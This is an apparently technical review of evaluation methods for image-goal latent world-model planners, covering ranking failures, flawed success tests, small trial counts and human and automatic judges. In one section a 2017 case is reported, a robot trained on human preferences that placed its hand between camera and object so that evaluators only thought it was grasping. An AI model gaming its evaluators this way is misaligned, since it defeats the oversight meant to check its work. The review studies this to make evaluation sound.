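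Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, sorted a planner's bad choices by cause. They ran 128 of the planner's final candidates from each starting state. If scoring the real outcomes by latent distance would have led to a nearly optimal choice, they counted the bad choice as a prediction failure. Otherwise, they counted it as a distance failure. Across six combinations of model and task, prediction failures occurred in 28–94% of states and distance failures in 0–20%.

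The search size may explain part of the disagreement. Zhang and Li ran this control after a small search in which only about a quarter of Push-T episodes had a successful candidate. Most candidates were probably still far from the goal, where latent distance may have levelled off, as it does for LeWorldModel. Lu and colleagues used the planners' full search, whose final candidates are likely to be closer to the goal. The studies also measure error differently, as Min and colleagues include only the block, while Zhang and Li also include the pusher.

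Cube is a harder case for the latent distance. Min and colleagues found that the distance was uninformative about the cube's final position for all five model families, even when it was computed from real outcomes. Lu and colleagues still counted more prediction failures than distance failures on Cube with LeWorldModel. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because a distance can rank a whole set of candidates badly and still put a good one at the top.

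### The breakdown on Meta-World

On reach-wall, the top-scored candidate in the last round was about as good as a random pick, with a 95% interval for the regret of 0.87 to 1.02. Among recorded action sequences, the top-scored one was much worse than a random pick. In 26% of episodes at least one recorded sequence reached the goal, but the top-scored one never did. Scoring real outcomes instead of predicted ones lowered the regret on that set only from 1.99 to 1.75, so prediction error explains little of the regret.

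Most of the apparent skill behind the much better first-round figure of 0.34 had nothing to do with the particular goal. In the wrong-goal control with real outcomes, the regret was 0.33 for the right goal and 0.41 for another episode's goal. This can happen when one kind of movement is good for almost every goal in the test, because a score that favours that movement does well without using the goal image.

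Zhang and Li scripted 32 candidate actions for each of 750 reach-wall starts, and JEPA-WM never ranked a best candidate first. In 745 cases, its top choice held the gripper still or moved it at random. Scoring the real outcomes ranked a best candidate first in 55% of the 100 starts they checked, but scoring them against the wrong goal did so in 58%. In 619 of the 750 starts, the best candidate was the same full-strength movement in one direction.

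The reach-wall results cover one model, with a smaller search than its released settings use. The candidate action sequences also last only 30 of the 100 steps the task allows, and the ground-truth measure is the gripper's straight-line distance from the goal. A sequence that has begun a sensible detour around the wall could therefore count as poor.

### Why planning succeeds anyway

Zhang and Li next let the planners control whole episodes on the other three tasks. They compared the small search with the released one, which uses 30 rounds of 300 candidates. The planner either made one plan and carried it out in full, or replanned after every five time steps. All the success rates are final-step rates. The planner carries out the average of the best-scored candidates in the last round, so its success rate can differ slightly from that of the top-scored candidate.

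| JEPA-WM | Any final candidate succeeds | Top-scored succeeds | Random one succeeds | One plan | Replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze, small search | 90.3% | 56.2% | 34.0% | 61.8% | 89.6% |
| PointMaze, released search | 91.7% | 75.7% | 76.9% | 77.1% | 91.0% |
| Push-T, small search | 26.4% | 18.1% | 1.8% | 12.5% | 36.1% |
| Push-T, released search | 68.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 67.4% | 68.1% |
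| Wall, small search | 36.1% | 29.9% | 3.9% | 27.1% | 54.9% |
| Wall, released search | 84.0% | 74.3% | 71.7% | 73.6% | 87.5% |

After the released search, picking the top-scored candidate is hardly better than picking one at random. On Push-T, the final candidates nearly always succeed or fail together, with mixed outcomes in only 14 of the 144 episodes. The score is useful earlier, when the search uses it to choose which candidates to build on in each of 30 successive rounds. On Push-T, this raised the success rate of a randomly picked candidate from 1.8% to 66.7%.

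In PointMaze, by contrast, a successful candidate went unchosen in about 16% of episodes even after the released search. Replanning made up for this by letting the planner correct its course, and success reached 91.0%.

Replanning also means searching more often, so part of its benefit could come from the extra search. That doesn't seem to be the case on PointMaze, where replanning with the small search scored 1,920 candidates per episode and succeeded more often than planning once with 9,000. On Push-T, one larger search worked better than replanning. When Zhang and Li gave a single plan 1,920 candidates too, it succeeded in 70 episodes, compared with 52 for replanning.

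Gao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *IMWM*, attribute the failures to the search instead. They replaced LeWorldModel's predictor with the simulator and kept the latent distance. In 127 of 139 failed Cube episodes and 86 of 87 failed Two-Room episodes, none of the logged candidates reached the goal. When at least one candidate did reach it, the latent distance almost always ranked a successful one first.

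That last result is weaker than it sounds, because 93–95% of the candidates in that case were successful, so a random pick would nearly always have succeeded too. The score can also cause a lack of successful candidates. The search uses the score to select which candidates survive each round, so a misleading distance can steer the search away from the goal until no good candidates remain.

### What a success rate leaves out

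A model can have a high success rate, measured from true positions, even when its latent score is poor. JEPA-WM reached about 90% on PointMaze at both search sizes. At one size, its top-scored candidate missed more than a third of the available successes, and at the other it did no better than a random final candidate. The 90% success rate is therefore weak evidence of how well the model's latent distance would work as a reward elsewhere.

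Zhang and Li recommend also reporting the success rate without replanning and the ranking measured on candidates that researchers have actually run. Lu and colleagues also recommend measuring on a fixed set of such candidates, because two models that plan for themselves search different actions and visit different states.

Feedback is a legitimate part of control, because a deployed planner can keep observing after its first step. A user who wants the ball at its goal should therefore care about the 91% success rate with feedback, not the 77% rate from a single plan. Zhang and Li agree, and treat the single-plan rate as a diagnostic, not as a fairer replacement. The 91% measures whether the whole system works, but it can't be used to determine which part to improve or whether the latent distance would work with less search.

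Feedback doesn't correct every poor choice of action. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) tested planners on 16 Meta-World tasks. For distant goals, replanning raised success only from 23% to 30%. Planning as far ahead as the goal raised it to 47%, and giving the planner nearby intermediate goals from an expert raised it to 76%.

They also ran a planner that used the simulator to predict outcomes and scored them by the true distance of the hand and objects from the target. Looking five steps ahead, it succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away and 41% when it was 20 steps away. So a planner whose plans stop short of the goal can choose badly even without an encoder. This is less of a concern for Zhang and Li's closed-loop results, because each plan covered the whole episode.

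### Better ranking and closed-loop success

If poor ranking causes failures, a better score should raise the success rate, as it did on Two-Room. *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026; first titled *Beyond Euclidean Proximity*) kept LeWorldModel fixed and replaced only the planner's score with a learned estimate of how many steps apart two states are. For distant goals, the rank correlation between the score and the true remaining path rose from 0.01 to 0.58, and success rose from 7.0% to 96.7%.

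In a related test with one model, success with the original latent distance was still 2.5% after a much larger search. So the score can cause a lack of good candidates on Two-Room. Singh (2026) got a similar result in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*. With a separately trained version of LeWorldModel, changing only the score raised success on distant goals from 26% to 98%.

The results were different on Push-T. Li and colleagues used privileged state to train a new score for the task, then tested it alone and combined with latent distance. They ranked a fixed set of candidates with each score and separately measured first-hit success with the planner in control.

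| Score, goals 50 steps ahead | Rank correlation with true distance | True distance after the chosen candidate | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent distance | 0.49 | 156.6 | 40.0% |
| Learned score | 0.96 | 127.6 | 42.0% |
| Both combined | 0.82 | 139.2 | 52.7% |

The learned score ranked the candidates almost perfectly, and better than the combined score did, but it raised the success rate by two percentage points, compared with nearly 13 for the combined score. With goals 75 steps ahead, the combined score cut the average final distance from 220 to 104, but the success rate rose only from 16% to 22%.

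The actions that the latent score ranks highest can still fail, partly because the test is pass-or-fail. An action that ends 128 units from the goal fails, just like one that ends 157 units away. Li and colleagues also point to errors in prediction, contact with the block and recovery from mistakes. Ranking a fixed set of actions well can't fix these problems, and the planner will consider a different set during its own search.

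The gain can also disappear when success is already high. Lu and colleagues trained DINO-WM's predictor further on Push-T, which closed 57% of the gap between choices based on its predictions and choices based on real outcomes. With replanning, success went from 91% to 90%, which is within the noise, although the final states were closer to the goal.

Zhang and Li also tried to improve the ranking. On PointMaze, they trained a score to estimate how many frames apart two images were, and it roughly halved the regret on a fixed set of candidates. In the planner, however, successes fell from 33 to 28 out of 48 when they used the score to choose among the final candidates, and to 21 when they used it throughout the search.

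This resembles the earlier mismatch, but the regret counted the ball's velocity as well as its position, while the success test counted only position. Across the two uses of the new score, it failed in 28 cases where the original planner succeeded. In 25 of them, the new score's plan ended closer to the goal when velocity was included, but no closer in position.

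## Errors in the ground-truth success test

A success test uses true positions, but someone still has to choose which positions count, how close to the goal they must be, and when to check them. Each choice can make a success rate misleading, most clearly in the Cube task.

### Cubes that start at their goal

The usual success test in Cube checks only that the cube's centre is within 4 cm of its goal. In the 25 recorded steps between the start and the goal image, the arm may have only moved towards the cube, or away from it after putting it down. In either case, the cube starts at its goal, and the episode can count as a success even if the arm does nothing.

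*LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 42.7% of episodes on Cube. The paper also shows, frame by frame, an episode in which a policy's gripper never reaches its pose in the goal image. The episode still passes because the cube stays within 4 cm of its goal position throughout.

Fu and colleagues corrected the test by also requiring the gripper to be within 4 cm of its goal position, which lowered the zero-action baseline to 2.7%. They report the same baselines for all ten of their environments, each averaged over three sets of 50 episodes.

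| Environment | Doing nothing | Random actions |
|---|---|---|
| Cube, usual test | 42.7% | 44.0% |
| Cube, gripper also checked | 2.7% | 4.7% |
| ToolHang (precise tool placement) | 22.7% | 26.0% |
| Two-Room | 7.3% | 25.3% |
| PointMaze, large version | 6.0% | 9.3% |
| Reacher | 3.3% | 12.0% |
| Transport (two arms pass an object) | 3.3% | 2.7% |
| Scene (cube, drawer, window and buttons) | 2.7% | 2.7% |
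| Puzzle (a grid of buttons) | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Push-T | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| DrawerCleanup | 0.0% | 6.0% |

An agent that does nothing can pass the success test, mostly because the goals are close to the starting state. When Fu and colleagues scored Cube as a complete task, doing nothing passed only 4.7% of the time.

ToolHang has a milder, uncorrected version of the problem. Its recordings are human demonstrations that last 480 frames on average, so little probably changes in 25 steps. LeWorldModel scored 35.4% there, only about 13 points more than doing nothing. LeWAM scored 94.7%, which easy episodes can't explain.

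Episodes that start solved are also useless for finding embedding-only matches. If the cube is already in place, an agent only has to move its arm to the position shown in the goal image for the whole scene to match.

### Correcting a success rate for solved starts

Suppose a fraction f of the episodes start solved and stay solved. A reported success rate S then means that the agent solved this share of the others:

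(S − f) / (1 − f)

If 73% of episodes start solved, a reported success rate of 80% means that the agent solved about 26% of the rest (7 of every 27).

Hara and Suzuki (2026), in *Supervise What Decides Success*, provide a check on this formula. In their evaluation of LeWorldModel on Cube, 745 of 2,000 trials started with the cube within tolerance and immediately counted as successes. The overall success rate was 68.5%. The formula gives a success rate of 49.8% for the other 1,255 trials, and their direct count gave 49.7%.

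The formula doesn't work if the agent fails episodes that started solved. Bhosikar and colleagues found that 183 of their 250 Cube episodes (73.2%) began inside the 4 cm region. LeWorldModel's planner passed 81.4% of those and 38.8% of the other 67, for an overall rate of 70.0%. An agent that left every cube where it was would have scored higher, at 73.2%, although they didn't run such an agent and a few cubes might have moved anyway, for example by slipping out of the gripper. The formula would give a negative share for the 67 episodes that started unsolved, so it's better to report the two groups separately.

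The three papers report different rates of solved starts, although all of them used goals 25 steps ahead and a 4 cm tolerance. Fu and colleagues' 42.7% comes from only 150 episodes, so chance could explain its difference from Hara and Suzuki's 37%. Chance can't explain the third paper's 73%, and none of the papers accounts for it. Researchers therefore can't safely use a zero-action baseline from another paper and need to measure it on their own episodes.

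Trials that start solved also shrink the measured differences between agents. Hara and Suzuki retrained LeWorldModel in a way that raised its Cube success by 3.4 points overall, but by 5.4 points on the trials that didn't start solved. *Rethinking Actions* (Yang, Ai and colleagues, 2026) still uses the benchmark's uncorrected success test and gives no zero-action baseline. It reports 63.6% for LeWorldModel on Cube and 98.8% for its own planner. If 43% of those episodes started solved, LeWorldModel solved about 36% of the rest and the new planner about 98%, so the true gap may be larger than the published one.

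### Cube success with hardly any search

The zero-action baseline matters most when success rates are low. Hu and colleagues tested five search budgets, in which the planner scored from 30 to 9,000 predicted outcomes per plan. At the smallest budget, LeWorldModel and its two retrained versions still succeeded on 54–60% of Cube episodes, and DINO-WM on 51–54%.

These rates are only about 9 to 17 points above the 42.7% that Fu and colleagues measured for doing nothing, though they look respectable for so little search. Hu and colleagues don't report a zero-action baseline for their own episodes, so the table shows what their results would mean under each of the three published shares of episodes that start solved. The last three columns assume that solved episodes stay solved.

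| Planner and budget | Reported success | Share of the rest solved if 37% start solved | If 43% do | If 73% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel, smallest, standard search | 53.8% | 27% | 19% | Worse than doing nothing |
| SCALE, smallest, refined search | 59.8% | 36% | 29% | Worse than doing nothing |
| LeWorldModel, largest, standard search | 67.6% | 49% | 43% | Worse than doing nothing |
| SCALE, largest, refined search | 76.8% | 63% | 59% | 14% |

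With the standard search, cutting the budget from largest to smallest lowered LeWorldModel's success from 92.3% to 33.8% on Push-T, but only from 67.6% to 53.8% on Cube. If 43% of the Cube episodes started solved, success on the rest fell from 43% to 19%. That drop of more than half is close to the one on Push-T, so the smaller drop in Cube's overall success may not mean that Cube needs much less search.

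### Which positions should count

Adding the gripper to the test is one way to correct it, but it also changes what the test measures. A task like Cube has at least four reasonable tests.

| What must match the goal | Suits a user who wants | What a pass or fail can hide |
|---|---|---|
| The cube | The cube moved, wherever the arm ends up | The arm is far from its place in the picture, or another object has been knocked over |
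| The hand | The arm in a particular pose | The cube never moved |
| The hand and the cube | The literal image, as far as these two go | The cube needed no moving, or a failed episode missed only the hand |
| Every object, undisturbed | One change and nothing else | A failed episode may have moved the right object and nudged another |

Fu and colleagues call the passes under the cube-only test "spurious successes". That label seems too harsh if the user only wants the cube in place, since leaving a correctly placed cube alone is the right behaviour. The mistake is choosing episodes in which the cube doesn't need to be moved. Researchers could exclude those episodes and keep the cube-only test, much as You and colleagues excluded episodes that already passed at the start.

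The argument for checking the hand is that the arm appears in the image, so a latent planner may use part of its search to match the arm. A test that checks only the cube ignores this, so it can understate how well latent distance reflects what the image shows.

A test that checks only the hand's position suits a pure reaching task. On a task with an object, it would count the agent in the hand-and-puck example as successful, even though that agent moves only its hand. LEXA's kitchen test requires every other object to be undisturbed. This is useful if the user would mind a spilled kettle, but it makes the success rate a poor measure of how often the agent moved the object it was supposed to move.

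The combined test no longer gives credit for doing nothing, but an agent that matched only its hand to the goal could still pass roughly 40% of episodes. In those episodes the cube starts in place, so the agent only has to move its hand.

Another experiment by Fu and colleagues suggests how large this effect can be. They started every Cube episode at the first frame of a recording and varied how far ahead the goal was. LeWorldModel and LeWAM both succeeded 100% of the time with goals 25 steps ahead, but with goals 50 steps ahead, LeWorldModel's success rate fell to 0% and LeWAM's to 88%. This is probably because the recorded arm only approaches the cube in the first 25 steps and has moved it by step 50. That is a guess, since they don't report how far the cube moved, but LeWorldModel's perfect score at 25 steps is poor evidence that it can move a cube.

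### When success mostly means reaching

Hara and Suzuki tested latent planners on two further simulated tasks: stack, in which a robot arm puts one cube on another, and coffee, in which it inserts a pod into a coffee machine. For both, they wrote a combined test that requires the object to be within 4 cm of its goal and the hand within 2 cm. They labelled a trial "reach-only" if the object started within 4 cm of its goal, because moving the hand was then enough to pass, and "manipulation" otherwise.

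A planner modelled on DINO-WM succeeded in 32.0% of stack trials overall, and LeWorldModel succeeded in 30.1%. The DINO-WM-based planner succeeded in 61.2% of reach-only trials but only 5.7% of manipulation trials, so almost all of its successes came from reach-only trials. LeWorldModel succeeded in 16.1% of manipulation trials.

They also tried to improve LeWorldModel by training its embedding to record the positions used in the success test. They used a linear layer to predict those positions from both the real and the predicted embeddings, and added its error to the training objective. After training, they removed the layer and planned with ordinary latent distance. The table shows how success on stack changed, in percentage points, when they trained on the hand's position, the objects' positions or both.

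| Positions used in training | All trials | Reach-only | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original success rate) | 30.1% | 44.8% | 16.1% |
| Hand | −1.3 | +5.9 | −8.2 |
| Objects | −0.4 | −7.9 | +6.8 |
| Both | +5.1 | +9.1 | +1.2 |

Training on the hand alone made the planner better at reaching and worse at moving cubes. The two changes nearly cancelled out, so the overall success rate barely changed. The final positions show the same pattern. In manipulation trials that both models failed, the original model left the hand a median of 5.1 cm and the object a median of 9.8 cm from their goals, while the hand-trained model left them 3.2 cm and 11.1 cm away. This is a mild form of the hand-and-puck failure, which a single pass rate would have hidden.

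The sizes of these effects are uncertain because each row comes from one trained model. Hara and Suzuki trained five models with both positions, using different settings and random seeds, and the overall gain ranged from 1.4 to 11.4 points. Hand-only training gave more consistent results, as all three versions improved on reach-only trials and got worse on manipulation trials.

Training on both positions also raised success on Push-T, by 3.5 points. On coffee, it made no significant difference, while training on the object alone added 3.9 points. Hara and Suzuki recommend training on every position in the test, since this never significantly lowered success. But any flaw in the test then affects the model too. On Cube, training on the cube's position raised the success rate, but the test covers only the cube, so it couldn't have shown whether the planner got worse at placing its hand, as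 it did on stack.

Even a test that includes both the hand and the object may depend mostly on one of them. Push-T's test combines them in a single distance:

√(pusher error² + block error²) < 20 units, and block angle error < 20°

In LeWorldModel's trials, the pusher typically accounted for 86% of the squared distance. When Hara and Suzuki scored the block and pusher separately, the block was within 15 units and 20 degrees of its goal in 93.3% of trials, but the pusher was within 10 units of its goal in only 23.5%. Training on the pusher's position raised official success from 91.5% to 93.5%, while the block's pass rate rose only from 93.3% to 93.4%. The planner had mainly got better at placing the pusher, but a reader could easily take the gain in official success as better pushing.

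### How close is close enough

Hara and Suzuki first considered a 4 cm tolerance for the hand, to match the object's. With that tolerance, 5.4% of stack trials and 22.4% of coffee trials already passed at the start. They chose 2 cm instead, before running their training experiments. They also rescored LeWorldModel's trials with other hand tolerances, keeping the object's at 4 cm.

| Hand tolerance | Stack, solved at start | Stack, success | Coffee, solved at start | Coffee, success |
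|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | Not given | 0.7% | Not given | 4.7% |
| 2 cm | 1.7% | 30.1% | 9.0% | 34.1% |
| 3 cm | Not given | 48.3% | Not given | 49.0% |
| 4 cm | 5.4% | 58.7% | 22.4% | 60.2% |

The same planner can therefore score anywhere from 1% to 59% on the same stack trials. However, the 1 cm figures are probably too low, because a trial ended as soon as it passed the 2 cm test and the rescoring used the positions at that moment. The hand might have come within 1 cm in some of those trials if they had continued.

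The tolerance can also change which model looks better. On stack, the hand-trained model was 1.3 points behind the original at 2 cm, which could be chance, and 5.3 points behind at 4 cm, which probably isn't. A loose hand tolerance makes the hand easy to place, so the result depends more on the object, where the hand-trained model is weaker. The model trained on both positions was ahead at every tolerance, although at 1 cm almost every trial failed and its lead was negligible.

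A tolerance also has to be small compared with the movement the goal requires. In 335 of the 2,000 stack trials, the object's goal was between 0.1 and 4 cm from its starting position. The goal image shows a real change in these trials, but the object passes the test even if the agent never moves it.

A test can have a low zero-action baseline and still accept states unrelated to its goal. Hara and Suzuki checked for this by comparing each of their 2,000 goals with 200 states from other recordings. Their test would have accepted 0.15% of these states for stack and 4.7% for coffee. For coffee, a test of the pod's position alone would have accepted 24.6%, presumably because the pod ends up in the machine in every recording. Coffee goals differ mainly in the hand's position, so dropping the hand from the test would make it much weaker.

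### When to check

Fu and colleagues report first-hit success, which counts a pass at any moment, as do Hara and Suzuki. For planners that control whole episodes, Zhang and Li report final-step success. These rates aren't comparable. Giving the agent more time can raise first-hit success but never lower it, whereas final-step success can fall if the agent uses the extra time to undo its work.

First-hit scoring also counts accidental passes through the goal as successes. This probably explains why random actions succeeded much more often than doing nothing on Two-Room (25.3% against 7.3%) and Reacher (12.0% against 3.3%).

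The coffee task shows that planners can approach a goal and then move away from it. In 44% of LeWorldModel's failed reach-only trials, the hand came within 4 cm of its goal but ended at least 2 cm farther away than at its closest point. In the failed trials where the hand came that close, its median distance from the goal was 3.6 cm at the end of the first plan and 8.4 cm at the end of the trial, after replanning. A trial stops and counts as a success once the hand is within 2 cm of its goal with the pod in place, so it is unknown in how many successful trials the hand would also have drifted away if the trial had continued.

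The timing rule also determines how episodes that start solved are scored. Hara and Suzuki counted them as successes immediately, so those 745 Cube trials don't test the planner. Bhosikar and colleagues don't state their rule, but they evidently didn't count a start inside the region as an immediate success, because the planner failed 34 of the 183 episodes that began there. If they had checked after the first action, nearly all of these episodes would probably have passed too, since a cube can't travel far in one step.

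If those 34 failures are final-step failures, the planner moved a correctly placed cube out of its goal region in about one episode in five, perhaps while trying to match the arm. First-hit scoring would have counted all 34 as successes.

For a user who wants the cube to stay where the picture shows it, final-step success is the better measure. First-hit success makes sense if something else will stop the robot when it reaches the goal. In these simulations, the success test stops the robot, but it relies on privileged state that a robot working from camera images wouldn't have. Fu and colleagues say they use first-hit success to keep their results comparable with LeWorldModel's published evaluation.

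## Physical robots and human judgement

On a physical robot, researchers have to measure where the objects end up, or look at the outcome and decide whether it matches the goal. Papers often include little detail about how researchers did this, and there are few trials because each takes a person's time.

### Skew-Fit's door

Pong and colleagues trained a robot arm to pull a door to the angle shown in a goal image. After every seven and a half minutes of practice, they tested it on five goals and marked each one as a pass or fail by looking at the door's angle in the last state, regardless of the hand's position. RIG on its own started to open the door only after five hours. With Skew-Fit, the robot opened it occasionally after three hours and nearly always succeeded after five and a half. The paper reports a 95% success rate for Skew-Fit.

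A single round of five goals can't produce a rate of 95%, so the figure probably combines at least four rounds. Pong and colleagues don't give the number of trials or the tolerance for the angle, or say whether the judge knew which agent was running. The door opened to at most 45 degrees. A judge can easily tell an open door from a closed one, but 30 and 35 degrees look much alike. The result is therefore good evidence that the robot learned to open the door, but weaker evidence that it matched the angle in the picture.

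They also didn't return the door to a fixed position after each episode. If this applied to the test episodes too, some may have started with the door already near the next goal's angle, like the solved starts in Cube. They didn't report a zero-action baseline, which would show how often this happened.

### Distributional planning networks on a robot arm

Yu and colleagues tested DPN, the encoder that did best on their simulated rope, on a physical robot arm. In the reaching task, the arm had to hover over a given point on a table, and the true distance from the hand to that point came from the robot's own readings. After about three hours of reinforcement learning per reward, the agents trained with DPN and with the inverse model ended about equally close to the goal, while the agent trained with the variational autoencoder ended considerably farther away.

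In the pushing task, the arm had to push one of two stuffed animals from the middle of the table to the front. The agent trained with DPN's reward got the toy to its goal. According to the paper, the inverse model's agent pushed the toy to the middle of the table at best. The appendix gives the middle as the starting position, so this agent may hardly have moved the toy.

Yu and colleagues plotted the latent distance along one trajectory of the inverse model's agent and found that it was already small in the early images, so the agent was getting a good reward for doing nothing. This is the clearest example in these papers of a physical robot matching the goal in the embedding only, although it comes from a single trajectory.

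Each policy got only three test runs, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers measured the toy's position. For each agent, they tested the saved version with the highest learned reward. A user without access to true positions would have to do the same, but a misleading reward can then harm both the training and the choice of which version to keep.

### V-JEPA 2-AC

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes V-JEPA 2-AC, a latent planner. The researchers trained its encoder on ordinary video, froze it, and then trained the predictor on about 62 hours of robot recordings. The planner minimises the sum of absolute differences between the predicted and goal embeddings. It plans one action at a time and takes a new image after each one. The researchers ran it on two robot arms in two labs that didn't appear in the training data.

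On three reaching tasks, they plotted the hand's true distance from its goal. The hand came within 4 cm each time, and the distance fell at every step. For tasks with objects, they reported success rates from ten trials per task in each lab, varying the object's location and the arm's starting pose. They compared these rates with those of Octo, a policy that learned by imitating recorded actions and also takes a goal image. The table adds the two labs' results together.

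| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC, successes in 20 | Octo, successes in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 20 | 20 |
| Grasp a cup | 13 | 3 |
| Grasp a box | 5 | 0 |
| Move a held cup | 15 | 3 |
| Move a held box | 15 | 14 |
| Pick up and place a cup | 16 | 3 |
| Pick up and place a box | 13 | 2 |

Both agents reached every point, so the reaching score doesn't show how differently they handled the cup. In one of the labs, the researchers also tried a planner built on Cosmos, a video-generation model. It succeeded in 80% of reaching trials but never placed a cup or a box.

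For picking and placing, the planner received three goal images in turn: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the final goal. It switched between them after a fixed number of steps. These success rates therefore don't show that the planner could have planned the whole task from the final image alone.

The paper doesn't name a judge or give a success rule for grasping and placing, so one result is hard to interpret. V-JEPA 2-AC placed the box in 13 of 20 trials but grasped it in only 5 of 20, although placing a box normally requires grasping it first. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about once in 40 times. Perhaps the grasping test was stricter, the gripper had more time to close in the longer task, or the arm sometimes pushed the box into place.

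The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well across all the experiments. The success rates are for that position, and the paper's measurements show that moving the camera rotates the direction of the planned movements.

### What 15 trials can distinguish

If an agent succeeds in 12 of 15 trials (80%), the exact 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is 52% to 96%. The lower limit is the rate at which 12 or more successes would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which 12 or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time.

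| Successes in 15 trials | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 15 | 78–100% |
| 12 | 52–96% |
| 8 | 27–79% |
| 0 | 0–22% |

Twelve successes would rule out the 43% zero-action baseline that Fu and colleagues measured on Cube, but not a baseline of 73%, the share of solved starts that Bhosikar and colleagues found.

Showing that one agent is better than another takes an even larger difference. If each gets 15 trials and the first succeeds 12 times, the second can succeed at most 5 times for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for comparing two counts. Two equally good agents would differ by as much as 12 against 7, a gap that looks convincing in a bar chart, about 13% of the time.

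V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in placing the cup 16 times and Octo 3 times, a difference far too large to be explained by chance. The two were effectively tied at moving a held box, with 15 successes for V-JEPA 2-AC and 14 for Octo. V-JEPA 2-AC also placed the box in 8 of 10 tries in one lab and 5 of 10 in the other, which isn't good evidence that the labs differed.

A small set of trials can also miss an occasional failure. If one episode in ten is an embedding-only match, 15 trials have a 21% chance of including none.

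Measuring distance gives more information from the same trials. With 15 episodes each, RIG and its baseline differ in average puck distance by more than six standard errors. But more trials of the same agent still don't show how much better or worse an agent from another training run might be.

### What a viewer catches and misses

People are good at noticing the failure in the hand-and-puck example, because anyone who saw the start of the episode can see that the puck hasn't moved, even if it is small in the image. A viewer who watches the whole episode can also tell whether the arm pushed an object to its goal or knocked it there by accident. The two can look identical in the last frame, the only frame that counted in Skew-Fit's door test. Even if a user doesn't care how the object got there, an accidental success is poor evidence that the agent will succeed next time.

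Viewers are worse at judging small distances and brief events. *SafeStage* (2026), which tests whether simulated robots act safely, compared its automatic evaluators with people who watched 240 rendered episodes. Measured against the human labels, the evaluators had 95.81% precision and 98.77% recall. Those rates imply nine disagreements, including seven in which the evaluator reported a safety violation and the viewer saw none.

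Some of those seven may be the evaluators' mistakes, but the researchers warn that brief contacts and small gaps can be hard to see in video. They therefore use the human labels as a consistency check and don't treat them as error-free. A plug resting on the rim of its socket could similarly mislead a viewer.

### When the camera hides the failure

A case from 2017 shows how an agent can exploit a viewer's limited view. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on people's choices between pairs of short video clips. A network learned to predict these choices, and its predictions served as the agent's reward. OpenAI's announcement of the work describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it placed its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to the evaluators to be grasping it. In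 response, the researchers added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

That agent trained on human judgements. An image-goal agent trains on latent distance instead, but its reward has the same gap because it depends only on what the camera shows. If two arrangements of the scene produce the same image, every encoder gives them the same embedding, and a person who sees only that image can't tell them apart either. So when a hand hides an object, or an object is a few centimetres too close to the camera, the encoder and the viewer may make the same mistake.

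The overlap is only partial, because a person who knows the task will look at the puck even if it has little effect on the latent distance. A judge who uses the agent's camera can therefore catch failures that the encoder underweights, but not failures that the camera doesn't show. Someone standing beside the robot can catch both. Papers should therefore report what the judge saw, but they don't do so in any detail for any of the three robot experiments above.

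### Blind paired comparison

A judge may also favour one agent without meaning to, especially if the judge helped to build it. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, address this with double-blind comparisons at seven academic institutions. The robots follow written instructions instead of goal images, but the procedure would work for either:

1. A central server picks two policies at random and doesn't reveal which they are.
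2. The evaluator arranges a scene and chooses a task.
3. The evaluator runs both policies in turn, restoring the starting conditions as closely as possible between them.
4. The evaluator gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, says which one did better, and explains why.

The server then combines the preferences into a ranking. The standard way to do this is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each policy an ability θ and sets the probability that A beats B to

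1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_A − θ_B)))

Two policies with equal abilities each win half the time, and a difference of 1 in ability gives the better policy a 73% chance of winning. Atreya and colleagues extended the model to allow for differences between tasks, because a task that is very easy or very hard for both policies gives little information about which is better.

Evaluators ran 612 paired comparisons of seven policies. After each comparison, the evaluator also ran and scored the other five policies on the same task, which brought the total to 4,284 episodes. The ranking from the paired comparisons agreed better with the ranking from all these scores than did the ranking from a conventional evaluation with 17 fixed tasks and 44 episodes per policy. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

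This is good evidence that a modest number of blind comparisons can replace exhaustive testing. It is weaker evidence that the judgements were correct, because the reference ranking comes from the same evaluators scoring the same tasks. The conventional evaluation was also at a disadvantage because it used different tasks from the reference ranking.

Preferences can reflect more than success. Evaluators regularly gave two policies the same progress score but still preferred one, for example because it moved more quickly or confidently. An evaluation that uses preferences to compare image-goal agents would therefore also need to record whether the object reached its goal.

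Blind pairing also has practical limits. *RoboColosseum* (2026), a later system that, like RoboArena, uses paired physical trials, notes that RoboArena used a single type of robot and that its open-ended design makes it hard to vary one factor at a time.

### Automatic success classifiers

In *AutoEval*, Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) replaced the human judge with a success classifier, a network that predicts from the final camera image whether, for example, the drawer is open. They fine-tuned a general-purpose model on about 1,000 labelled images per scene and required more than 95% accuracy before using it. A second learned policy reset the scene between trials, so the robot could run day and night.

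The test covered six existing policies on five tasks, with 50 trials per combination, and compared the automatic system's success rates with those from human evaluation. The average correlation between the two was 0.942. Despite this correlation, the automatic system made some errors. Over all 1,500 trials, it counted 408 successes and people counted 379. Where the two counts for a policy and task differed, the automatic count was higher in ten cases and lower in two.

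The largest error was on a task where the robot had to fold a cloth.

| Policy | Automatic count, of 50 | Human count, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 13 | 12 |
| Open π0 | 12 | 3 |
| SuSIE | 9 | 10 |
| MiniVLA | 8 | 8 |
| Octo | 4 | 2 |
| SuSIE-LL | 0 | 0 |

The automatic system ranked Open π0 second, almost level with the best policy, whereas people ranked it fourth. The correlation over many tasks can be high despite an error like this, partly because most policies nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed on the other tasks, and those cases are easy to agree on.

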